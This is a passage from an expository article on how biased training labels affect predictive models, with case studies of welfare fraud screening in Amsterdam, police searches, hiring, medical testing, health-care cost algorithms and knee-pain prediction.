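The random forest had to predict who those individuals were, and the models predicted callbacks only weakly. On the unaltered data, the area under the ROC curve (AUC) was 0.576 for the random forest and 0.59 for the neural network. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random applicant who got a callback above a random applicant who didn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Relabelling lowered the AUC by about another 1 percent, or 2.1 percent with the discrimination doubled. A model that barely predicts who gets a callback is unlikely to be good at predicting whose callback depended on age.

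The same method produced the repaired test labels and the repaired training labels. The drop from 0.042 to 0.017 therefore shows that a model can learn the corrections, but it isn't independent evidence that they were right. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true record of which applicants deserved a callback.

The reported change in the gap, from −0.031 to 0.042, is 0.073, which is hard to reconcile with the other published numbers. With about 408 labels changed in each group, relabelling the test data could move the gap by at most 0.055, even if the model had selected every applicant whose label changed. Perhaps the experiment differed from its description. A smaller move could still reverse the gap's sign, so the warning about biased test labels may well hold, but the exact figures warrant some caution.

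In another experiment, Sariola and colleagues removed the advantage of randomization by resampling the data so that 90 percent of younger applicants and 10 percent of older ones listed Spanish, a skill that employers valued. For the equalized neural network, the gap was −0.11 on recorded labels and 0.27 on relabelled ones. Relabelling the training data still gave the smallest gap among the models tested on relabelled data, but the resulting model began to favour younger applicants. The algorithm equalizes callback rates, but they probably should not be equal in this sample, because an employer who ignored age and wanted Spanish speakers would call back more of the younger applicants.

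### A dataset with two labels per person

*A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML* (Lenders and Calders, 2022) presents biased and less biased labels for the same people. The researchers began with an existing dataset about students' free time, study habits and exam grades. They treated whether a student passed the exam as the fair label, since every student had a chance to show what they could do. For the biased labels, they gave participants limited information about each student and asked them to predict the grade. They expected stereotypes of boys as lazy and immature to affect the predictions, and a preliminary study confirmed a bias against male students.

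A developer can train a model on the participants' predictions and test it on the exam results. Simulated data allow the same test, but they are unlikely to capture the complexity and noise of real decisions, according to the abstract of *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, a longer account of the dataset. In this dataset, people produced the bias, so researchers didn't have to choose a formula for it that might favor a particular correction method. Lenders and Calders used the dataset to demonstrate massaging and situation testing. The benchmark *ABCFair* later used it to compare fairness methods, dividing students by sex and by their parents' education.

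The exam results are a better standard than the predictions, but they don't measure what a student would have achieved at a better school. The participants also had less information than the exam provided, so some of their errors came from ignorance rather than prejudice. And because this was an experiment, a wrong guess had no consequences for the student.

Few employers could build a dataset like this from their own records, because they don't see how rejected applicants would have done the job. Here, all the students sat the exam, including those the participants expected to fail.

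### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to repair a model trained on real decisions and then tested it on people applying for welfare. Caseworkers read each application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements or visit applicants at home. In 2019 the city began designing the model, called Smart Check, to take over the first screening. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors.

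Amsterdam trained its welfare model on 3,400 past investigations, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reported jointly by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's register of algorithms, lists information about income, assets, housing and earlier benefits among the inputs. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid features such as postal codes that could reveal a person's ethnic group.

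The city admitted that its staff had applied the training label "investigation-worthy" subjectively, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The training data also differed from the population the model would screen. More than half of the training cases had a positive label, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of beneficiaries.

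The reporters could not get individual records because of data protection law. They designed tests that the city ran on its own computers, and received totals for each group. For the original model, these showed:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, among people not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
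| Wrongly flagged, among people the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and against Dutch applicants on the last. The city decided to equalize the second measure, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

The figures also imply that about 47 percent of the Dutch cases and 60 percent of the non-Dutch cases had a positive label. That difference could reflect real errors in the applications, harsher investigators, or the way caseworkers chose whom to investigate. The city faced the same uncertainty as the employer in the two-worlds example.

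It then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined those the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than people with it. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

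The city ran the same check on its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women, so the model had not simply repeated their bias. One possible explanation is that caseworkers had sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds. Fewer of those investigations would then have found a problem, and a model trained only on investigated cases would have rated Dutch applicants as lower risk, turning a bias against them into a bias against other applicants.

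The city responded by reweighting the training data. A positive label here is bad for the applicant, so the city gave less weight to investigation-worthy cases involving non-Western nationals and more to those involving Western nationals. It did the reverse for cases not worth investigating. On the same applications as before, the model now wrongly flagged nearly equal shares of the two groups. But the difference between parents and people without children grew. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that the correction could leave migrant women at a disadvantage even if migrants as a whole no longer were.

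Encouraged by the results, the city ran a pilot from about April to August 2023 (its documents and the reporters give slightly different dates). The Algorithm Register entry describes the model as fairer than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 applications. It was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. Both differences were the reverse of those in the first test and matched the direction of the caseworkers' bias.

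Lighthouse Reports could not establish why the bias changed direction. The city had probably set the threshold for flagging too low, since positive labels were much more common in the training data than among new applicants. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not the change in bias. The reweighting may have overcorrected for the new applicants. Chance may also have contributed, because wrongly flagged people would have been only some of the 1,600.

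The test labels may also have been biased. An enforcement employee decided whether each flagged application was worth investigating, so "wrongly flagged" meant that this employee disagreed with the model. If employees dismissed suspicions about Dutch applicants more readily, the model would appear biased against Dutch applicants even if it had judged both groups equally well. The city had no audit study or other outside evidence that could have distinguished bias in the model from bias in the labels.

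The city's account of the pilot is more favourable than the reporters'. According to openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The reporters found that the model led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved investigation. In both accounts, the city couldn't rule out discrimination.

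Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about another year to test and refine the model. Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with an enormous bias. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Amsterdam went back to having caseworkers screen every application, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

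## Learning from outcomes instead of decisions

Premise 1 of the argument, that the labels are past decisions, was true in Amsterdam, where the labels were entirely opinions. But many organizations also record what happened after a decision. Police know whether a search turned up contraband, and lenders know whether a borrower repaid. A model trained on those outcomes doesn't have to reproduce the judgment of the police officer or loan officer. Their decisions still determined whose outcomes were observed, though. Depending on how a developer handles these selective labels, the model can inherit the earlier bias or reverse it.

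### Three labels from the same police records

In Rambachan and Roth's model of biased police searches, officers search white pedestrians whose risk reaches c and Black pedestrians whose risk reaches c − τ. Officers also notice things that nobody writes down, such as how a person behaves, but the developer sees only recorded facts, such as age, place and time.

Suppose 100 Black pedestrians have identical recorded facts. Officers correctly judge from the pedestrians' behavior that 20 of them each have a 50 percent chance of carrying contraband, 40 have a 15 percent chance and 40 have a 5 percent chance. On average, 18 of the 100 carry contraband. In this example, c is 30 percent. The table shows what a model trained on each of three labels would predict for these pedestrians as the officers' bias grows.

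| Risk at which officers search | Searched | Carrying, among those searched | Label: contraband, searched people only | Label: searched or not | Label: contraband, with the unsearched counted as carrying none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no bias) | 20 | 10 | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| 15% | 60 | 16 | 27% | 60% | 16% |
| 0% | 100 | 18 | 18% | 100% | 18% |

Suppose 100 white pedestrians have the same recorded facts and risks. Officers always search them at 30 percent, so the predictions for them stay in the first row.

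If the developer trains only on people whom officers searched, more bias against Black pedestrians lowers the model's predictions for them. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. In the second row, a model that recommends a search when its prediction is 30 percent or more would pick every white pedestrian of this kind and no Black ones. The prediction for white pedestrians is far too high because the training data includes only those whose behavior made officers suspicious. Biased officers searched more Black pedestrians whose behavior was ordinary, which made the data on Black pedestrians more representative.

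Models trained on the other two labels reproduce the bias. A model that predicts searches gives Black pedestrians in the second row a 60 percent chance of being searched and white ones a 20 percent chance. If the label instead counts everyone officers didn't search as carrying nothing, the model predicts that 16 percent of Black pedestrians and 10 percent of white ones carry contraband. The estimate for Black pedestrians is closer to the true rate, but the model still ranks them as riskier even though the two groups carry contraband equally often.

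The proof of the reversal takes one line. Write μ(x) for the true rate among people with recorded facts x, and U for how far a person's risk, as the officer sees it, lies above or below that rate. The model's prediction is then

μ(x) + E[U | U ≥ c − τ − μ(x)].

A larger τ lowers the bar, so the average of the values that clear it can only fall or stay the same.

The reversal also occurs where bias produces fewer labels instead of more. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have identical résumés. When managers interview them, they can tell that 20 in each group have a 90 percent chance of doing the job well, 30 have a 60 percent chance and 50 have a 30 percent chance. They hire applicants from group a who have at least a 50 percent chance, but require at least 80 percent from group b. Of the 50 they hire from group a, 36 do well (72 percent), compared with 18 of the 20 from group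 b (90 percent). A model trained on these hires will prefer group b, even though the managers discriminated against it. Both success rates are too high, since only 51 percent of all the applicants in each group would do well, and the rate for group b is further off because the managers set a higher bar for it.

By the same reasoning, if a college admits one group under less strict requirements, a model trained on its students' results may give that group lower scores.

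Rambachan and Roth checked the three results on New York City's records of police stops from 2008 to 2013, which cover more than 350,000 searches. They varied the bias by treating some people who had been searched as if they had not been. The officer's stated reason for the stop, such as carrying a suspicious object, served as the information hidden from the model. As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black pedestrians ranked in the top half of predicted risk when the model learned from search results, and more did when it learned from either of the other two labels. Because the researchers created the bias according to their own model, the test shows that the effect can appear in realistic data, but not that New York's officers behaved this way.

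### When the reversal fails

The reversal occurs only if officers know something useful that is not in the records. Otherwise, the people they search are no different from others with the same recorded facts, and more bias does not change the predictions.

The result also depends on the prejudice being what economists call taste-based discrimination, where the officers judge everyone's risk correctly but set a different bar for one group. Random errors in their judgment don't change the result if the errors are unrelated to who carries contraband and follow a fairly ordinary distribution. But stereotypes, or greater difficulty in judging one group, may change it. In the hiring example, suppose the managers judged group a as before but couldn't judge group b at all and hired 50 of them at random. About half of those hires would do well, compared with 72 percent from group a. The model would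 then rate group b lower, although the groups are equally good.

Finally, learning from outcomes requires measuring them correctly. If officers planted evidence on Black pedestrians or overlooked contraband on white pedestrians, the search results would contain the usual label bias. Rambachan and Roth assume the results have no such bias. They also compare the effects of more and less bias, but don't claim that the resulting model is fair at any given level of bias.

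### Untested patients recorded as healthy

Counting unseen outcomes as negative is common in medicine, where patients who were never tested for a disease are often recorded as not having it. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (Chang and Wiens, 2024) cites evidence that doctors test women too rarely for heart disease. A model trained on such records could recommend fewer tests for women, as we would expect from the third label in the police example.

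Their repair uses a second model that estimates how likely doctors were to test each patient. It works as follows:

1. Train a disease model on the patients whom doctors tested.
2. Keep the test results as labels, and give each untested patient the disease model's predicted probability as a provisional label.
3. Retrain the disease model on all these labels. An extra penalty lowers predictions for untested patients, and lowers them most for the kinds of patients whom doctors usually test.
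4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the predictions settle.

The penalty offsets the advantage that frequently tested groups would otherwise have in the predicted risks. In one simulation where doctors tested a quarter of patients, the median AUC was 0.787, compared with 0.657 for a model that treated untested patients as healthy. A model trained only on tested patients reached 0.815, but how well it ranked patients could differ much more between the two groups.

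Chang and Wiens also used hospital records of 5,301 patients, about 90 percent of whom had received a blood test relevant to sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. They hid some of the results to imitate biased testing. Their method reached an AUC of 0.620, close to the 0.633 of a model trained on all the results. However, three of the eight alternatives had smaller gaps between groups.

The method assumes that the recorded facts contain everything relevant to the disease, so it doesn't allow for the hidden information central to Rambachan and Roth's model, such as a doctor noticing that a patient looks unwell. It also provides no information about kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

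### Inconsistent decisions as accidental experiments

A prejudiced but inconsistent recruiter will sometimes interview people they would normally reject out of prejudice. Cowgill shows that a model can learn from these exceptions.

In his model, a recruiter repeatedly chooses one of two candidates to interview. The better candidate would pass with probability p₁ and the other with a lower probability, p₀. The recruiter earns a reward r if the candidate passes, but also gets a private benefit b from choosing the weaker type. A random influence η, such as mood or the weather, shifts the choice from one day to the next. The recruiter chooses the better candidate if

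r × p₁ + η > r × p₀ + b.

Call the probability of this q, which Cowgill assumes is at most one half. The training data record 1 for a candidate who passed and received an offer, and 0 for everyone else, including those whom the recruiter never interviewed. With enough data, the predictions approach q × p₁ for the better candidate and (1 − q) × p₀ for the weaker one. The algorithm therefore chooses the better candidate when

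q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀, or q > p₀ / (p₀ + p₁).

With pass rates of 60 and 20 percent, the recruiter has to choose the better candidate more than 25 percent of the time.

| Recruiter chooses the better candidate | Prediction for better candidate | Prediction for weaker candidate | Recruiter's pass rate | Algorithm's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 30% | 10% | 40% | 60% |
| 30% | 18% | 14% | 32% | 60% |
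| 20% | 12% | 16% | 28% | 20% |
| Never | 0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The third row is the worst case for automation. The recruiter's lapses gave the better candidate some chance, but the algorithm removes those lapses and hasn't learned enough to correct the prejudice. Large mistakes are the easiest to correct. If the pass rates were 60 and 50 percent, the recruiter would have to choose the better candidate more than 45 percent of the time for the algorithm to correct the prejudice.

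Engineers who favor models that closely fit past data may avoid the cases where a model could help most. A prejudiced recruiter's choices are easy to predict if they are consistent, but a model that fits them perfectly copies the prejudice. Inconsistent choices are harder to fit, but they contain the information needed to improve on them.

This is consistent with Rambachan and Roth, even though Cowgill's data also count people whom nobody interviewed as failures, because the two results concern different questions. Their theorem about this label implies that the prediction for the better candidate falls as the recruiter's prejudice grows, and here it falls from 30 to 18 to 12 percent. Cowgill asks whether the algorithm still chooses better than the recruiter did. The algorithm always picks the candidate with the higher prediction, so it can choose the better candidate even when it underrates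 them. In the second row, it chooses the better candidate although it rates them only 1.3 times as highly as the other, when the true ratio is 3.

The noise condition arises because Cowgill's engineers don't know whom the recruiter interviewed, not from selective labels as such. If they did know, they could train only on interviewed candidates, and the predictions would be 60 and 20 percent in each of the first three rows. With sufficient data, even rare lapses would then be enough. This approach works because recruiters in Cowgill's model know nothing useful that the engineers lack. If recruiters had interviewed only the most impressive members of the group they disliked, the trained model would overrate that group, as in Rambachan and Roth's hiring case.

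### A field experiment in hiring engineers

Cowgill tested an algorithm of this kind at a large company that was hiring software engineers. The company had trained it on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer, without correcting for recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. Over roughly a year, it scored about 40,000 applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10 percent chance of an offer. The company automatically gave interviews to a random half of these 800. Recruiters screened the other half as usual, and neither they nor the interviewers knew about the experiment.

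Recruiters on their own would have interviewed about half of the 800 candidates. The automatic interviews added about 30 percent of the 800, whom the algorithm selected but recruiters would have rejected. Most of the rest had withdrawn. Dividing the increase in offers by the increase in interviews gives the added candidates' success rate, which was 37 percent. They were 14 percent more likely to pass the interview and receive an offer than candidates whom both the algorithm and the recruiters had selected, and 18 percent more likely to accept.

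The added candidates more often came from less prestigious colleges, or lacked a referral or previous experience. Women and racial minorities also gained. The algorithm's weights did not reliably show which applicants it helped. Some characteristics had negative weights, but applicants with those characteristics still benefited from the switch to the algorithm because recruiters had penalized them more heavily.

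Interview results still depend on human judgment, and interviewers could see the candidates, so bias could affect these results too. Cowgill therefore compared the code that new engineers wrote. Those whom only the algorithm had chosen added and deleted more lines per day. This is a crude measure of productivity, but it doesn't depend on an interviewer's opinion, and company guidelines and reviews by colleagues limited how much engineers could pad their code.

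The experiment is good evidence that this algorithm improved on these recruiters, but the evidence for Cowgill's explanation is weaker. He reports that the largest gains came from applicants whom recruiters had judged inconsistently, but in the March 2020 draft the section on the role of noise has only a heading, and some comparison figures are blank.

### Exploring on purpose

Accidental experiments are inefficient because recruiters acting on mood don't favor the applicants a company has the most to learn about. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed an algorithm to find those applicants. They used 88,666 applications to a Fortune 500 company for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science. The company rejected about 95 percent of applicants based on their résumés, and about 90 percent of its interviews didn't lead to a hire.

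The researchers first built an ordinary supervised model, which predicts whether the company would hire an applicant after an interview. They trained it only on people whom the company had interviewed. Predicting the recruiter's choice, or counting everyone else as a failure, would have confused the decision with its quality, and they cite Rambachan and Roth on the bias this can bring. Their second model used an upper-confidence-bound rule, which gives each applicant the score

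predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty.

The uncertainty term is larger for applicants with a combination of characteristics that is rare in the training data. After every 100 applicants, both models updated on the outcomes of the people they had selected.

A simplified version of the rule uses the ordinary margin of error for a percentage. Suppose the company has interviewed 400 applicants of a familiar kind and hired 12 percent, and has interviewed 25 of an unfamiliar kind and hired 8 percent. An ordinary model selects the familiar kind because its hiring rate is higher. Adding the margin of error gives upper bounds of about 15 percent for the familiar kind and 19 percent for the unfamiliar kind, so the exploring rule selects the unfamiliar kind. If the company interviews another 100 applicants of the unfamiliar kind and their overall hiring rate stays at 8 percent, their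 upper bound drops to about 13 percent, and the rule selects the familiar kind again.

| Who selects | Black or Hispanic share of those selected | Women | Estimated share hired after an interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Ordinary supervised model | 4.2% | 41% | 32% |
| Upper-confidence-bound model | 24.3% | 38% | 27% |

The ordinary model cut the Black and Hispanic share by more than half, even though it learned from outcomes. Rambachan and Roth's reversal would have tended to raise that share if these recruiters had been prejudiced and had held useful hidden information, but Li, Raymond and Bergman found little sign of such information. Black and Hispanic applicants made up about 9 percent of interviewees but under 5 percent of hires, so they were less likely to get through the later stages. The ordinary model could have learned that pattern whether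 or not the later judgments were fair.

The exploring rule had no instruction to increase diversity. Black and Hispanic applicants received only slightly larger uncertainty bonuses on average, but with about one applicant in 18 getting an interview, small differences near the cut-off probably had a large effect on who was selected. The researchers also tried the ordinary model with a quota that matched selections to the makeup of the applicant pool, but its estimated hiring rate was only about 10 percent. They attribute this to the quota requiring about one Black or Hispanic applicant from every batch of 100, however strong or weak the batch was, whereas the exploring rule could take several from one batch and none from the next.

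### Estimating outcomes that nobody saw

The company never ran either model, so the researchers used three methods to estimate how applicants whom recruiters had rejected would have done in interviews.

They first looked only at people the company had interviewed, and picked the top half according to each method. The company had hired 17 percent of those chosen only by the exploring rule and 6 percent of those chosen only by a model of the recruiters' preferences. This comparison uses real outcomes, but it misses any value recruiters may have added earlier by screening out hopeless applicants.

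The figures of 32 and 27 percent come from a second method, inverse propensity weighting. If recruiters interviewed one in 20 applicants of a given kind, each one interviewed counts as 20. The method is sound only if chosen and rejected applicants with the same recorded facts would have done equally well, and if every kind of applicant had some chance of an interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) relies on similar assumptions to estimate how accurate and fair a model could be. Without the first assumption, it can give only a range of possible values for certain measures of error. The first assumption is fairly plausible at this company because recruiters never met applicants and saw little beyond a standardized form.

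The third method tests whether recruiters were using valuable hidden information. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had been using such information, the few applicants whom strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews, but they didn't. The researchers then examined borderline applicants, who got an interview only because they were assigned to a lenient recruiter. The company hired 8.5 percent of those with high scores from the exploring rule and 6.3 percent of those with low scores. The difference is in the expected direction but smaller than its margin of error.

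Even perfect estimates would only measure an applicant's chance of being hired, which managers decide. Li, Raymond and Bergman acknowledge this and describe their results as improvements by the company's own standards. They had performance ratings for only 180 employees and promotion records for 233. Higher scores from either model tended to go with better results, though the link was often too weak to rule out chance. Applicants whom recruiters would have favored were less likely to get a top rating.

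The historical data also limited what the exploring rule could learn. If it selected 50 theater majors and the company had interviewed only five of them, it could learn only from those five. Its uncertainty therefore stayed higher than it would in real use, so it kept selecting unfamiliar applicants. The share of 24.3 percent may be too high a forecast for a working system, where the bonuses would shrink faster. Neither model showed clear learning over the 16 months. But in a simulation where the researchers steadily raised the quality of Black applicants, the exploring rule detected the change much sooner than the ordinary model, which seldom selected the applicants who would have revealed it.

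### Feedback loops

A model that picks only the people it already rates highly also determines what its next training data will contain. Suppose two neighborhoods have the same amount of crime, but past records show 11 incidents in one and 10 in the other. Each day the police patrol the neighborhood with more recorded incidents and add what they find to the records. The gap in the records grows every day, and the police never return to the second neighborhood to learn that it has just as much crime.

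Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, prove in a mathematical model that police can keep returning to the same places regardless of the true crime rates. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop because they don't depend on where police patrol, but they don't remove it. The researchers show that changing the data fed into the system can remove the loop without changing the system itself. The general idea is to account for how much time police spend in each place. If they find nine incidents in nine days in one neighborhood and one incident in one day in another, the raw counts differ ninefold but the daily rates are the same. This adjustment is impossible for a place that police never visit, so some exploration has to continue.

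The loop is less regular when crime patterns shift. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) ran three systems on crime data from Baltimore. Bias grew over time in most scenarios. In the others, changes in reported and discovered crime had moved police attention to different neighborhoods, and the racial group receiving most of it had changed.

People may also respond to a published model, for instance by changing how they apply for loans. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) analyzes such responses when outcomes are observed only for accepted people. In one of its examples, the error measured on accepted people keeps falling until the model's setting reaches the end of its range. A lender that retrained only on accepted applicants would move the setting to that extreme, which could be a bad choice for applicants as a whole.

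### More data with the same bias

Exploration provides missing data about people whom nobody selected, but it doesn't correct bias in how someone grades them afterwards. Suppose 30 percent of a group's applicants deserve a job, but interviewers fail 40 percent of the deserving ones, so only 18 percent pass. After 25 interviews, the upper bound on the group's pass rate is about 33 percent, and the exploring rule may still select applicants from the group. After 1,000 interviews, the upper bound is about 20 percent, well below the 30 percent who deserve the job, and further interviews will only bring it closer to 18 percent.

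Cowgill's model has the same limit. If the better candidate's pass rate is 60 percent and the other's is 20 percent, interviewers who discounted the better candidate's successes by more than two-thirds would keep the algorithm from choosing that candidate, however inconsistent the recruiter was.

Li, De-Arteaga and Saar-Tsechansky (2022), in *More Data Can Lead Us Astray*, tested what happens when a developer pays for new labels without noticing that they are biased. They studied active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which unlabeled cases to have labeled next. Some versions also try to reduce the gap between groups while selecting cases.

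The first test treated the incomes in the Adult census data as biased labels for some fairer measure of what people deserve. It created true labels by changing randomly chosen women's labels to positive until women and men had equal rates of positive labels. The algorithm started with 10 labels and acquired up to 200 more. It was more accurate for women than for men when measured against the recorded labels, and the gap shrank as data came in. But against the constructed true labels, it was less accurate for women, and the gap grew. A method that directs new data to the group with the lower measured accuracy would therefore have helped men, even though the algorithm's true accuracy was lower for women.

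The second test used 1,471 Twitter posts, each labeled as offensive or not by about ten people. For each post, the researchers kept the label from the annotator with the worst record of bias against African American English. They treated the majority label from a more carefully instructed group as the truth. As the algorithm acquired more labels, the measured gap in accuracy approached zero while the true gap widened.

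Both tests make the problem easy to find. The first builds equal rates into its definition of the truth, and the second uses annotators chosen for being the most biased. They show that more data can make matters worse while the measurements improve, but not how often this happens.

### The cost of exploring on people

Exploration means making some decisions that look worse than the alternatives at the time. In the hiring study, the exploring rule's estimated hiring rate was 5 percentage points below the ordinary model's, or about five more unsuccessful interviews in every hundred. Because the number of interviews was fixed, some applicants with better predicted chances also lost their interviews. A company that had been hiring only 10 percent of its interviewees could easily accept these drawbacks.

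Exploration can do much more harm in other settings. A lender that explores gives loans to people who may be unable to repay them, and a court that explores releases defendants it knows little about. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes an algorithm that predicts the unseen outcomes and accounts for uncertainty in those predictions. In three partly simulated settings, it was nearly as fair as a system given every outcome. But it learns by making decisions, which the paper says may be infeasible when the consequences are serious. The paper leaves a version that learns from historical data for future work.

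It also matters whether selection helps or harms the person selected. A job applicant the model is uncertain about gains an interview. If police used the same rule to choose whom to search, officers would search the people least like those in their records, and might find nothing on most of them.

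## Changing what the model predicts and what it sees

A developer who trains on outcomes instead of decisions still has to choose which outcome to use. A model trained on hospital spending, for example, can overlook the sickest patients because spending is only a proxy for medical need. This can happen even if hospitals record spending accurately for every patient, so that the data contain no one's opinion and none of the gaps that come with selective labels. The developer can look for a label closer to the target. If there isn't one, limiting the model's inputs sometimes helps.

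### Medical spending as a proxy for need

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so they use software to pick the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one widely used algorithm with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of each patient's care the next year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost for the program, and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th.

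The algorithm treated the groups almost equally when judged by its own label, cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. But when the researchers linked the scores to health records, they found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, anemia and kidney failure.

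Both findings can be true because hospitals and doctors spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. With the same number of chronic illnesses, a Black patient cost $1,801 less per year. A model that predicted cost accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers point to other barriers, such as transport, work and child care, and to distrust of doctors or discrimination by them.

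Of the patients the hospital put forward automatically, 17.7 percent were Black. The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the share to 46.5 percent. The simulation used illnesses that doctors recorded during the year being predicted, which a real model would have to forecast. The figure therefore does not show the effect of fixing the algorithm, although people often quote it that way. So the researchers trained three new models that differed only in their label, and compared the 3 percent of patients each ranked highest.

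| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group it selected. That group accounted for a smaller share of total spending than the group selected by predicted costs, but for almost the same share of the avoidable costs that these programs are best at preventing.

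The best label depends on the program's purpose. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that predicting cost is reasonable if the aim is to save money, though they cite evidence that the programs work mainly by preventing medical crises. None of the three labels measures how much a patient would benefit from the program, which is what a hospital with few places most needs to know. The count of chronic conditions could also retain some of the old bias, since a patient who seldom sees a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

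Doctors made the final enrollment decisions but corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. Their share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among people with similar scores, and 29.2 percent if it had enrolled the same number of people by predicted chronic conditions.

### Who noticed, and what happened next

The researchers who found the problem had no contact with the algorithm's manufacturer, Optum, until they had finished. They had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, scores and label, and to health records that it didn't use. Optum then repeated the analysis on its own data about 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It could presumably have found the problem earlier by comparing the scores with illness instead of cost.

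In Optum's data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined health and cost. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a *Nature* news report in the AI Incident Database.

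New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth, Optum's parent company, to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it (FOX 5 NY, *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*). Senator Ron Wyden (2024) later told a Senate committee that such a flawed system had come to be widely used because "there was nobody watching". In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) draw on work with dozens of insurers, healthcare providers, technology companies and regulators, and conclude that biased algorithms are used throughout the American healthcare system.

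A developer may not need a large dataset to choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) compares the same three labels using a measure called AEquity. A sample of 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of those available, with equal numbers of Black and white patients, was enough to identify the label with the least bias. The method can only compare labels that someone has already collected.

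### Patients' pain instead of radiologists' grades

Researchers have long known that Black patients with arthritic knees report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to a radiologist. One explanation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee, such as from stress. Another is that radiologists' standard grading scale, which doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, misses something inside the knee. A model trained to predict radiologists' grades would probably miss it too.

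Emma Pierson and colleagues, including two of the researchers from the spending study, therefore trained a neural network to predict the pain patients reported. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 people and tested it on 1,295 others. As a secondary task, the network learned to predict the radiologists' grades and other features radiologists look for, which helped steer it towards medically relevant parts of the image.

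On a pain scale from 0 to 100, Black patients scored 10.6 points worse than other patients, nearly all of whom were white. Among patients with the same grade from radiologists, the gap was still 9.7 points, so the grades explained 9 percent of it. Among patients with the same network score, the gap was 6.1 points, so the network explained 43 percent. The network also explained more of the pain gaps by income and education than the grades did.

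| Pain gap | Size in points | Explained by radiologists' grades | Explained by the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between Black patients and others | 10.6 | 9% | 43% |
| By income (below or above $50,000) | 4.2 | 16% | 32% |
| By education (without or with a college degree) | 5.3 | 8% | 30% |

The network's scores predicted pain better than the radiologists' grades did even within each racial group, which suggests that it had not simply learned to recognize Black patients' knees and predict more pain for them. The makeup of the training data also mattered. When the researchers removed all Black patients, the network explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the grades did, compared with an average of 4.9 times for training sets of the same size that included Black patients.

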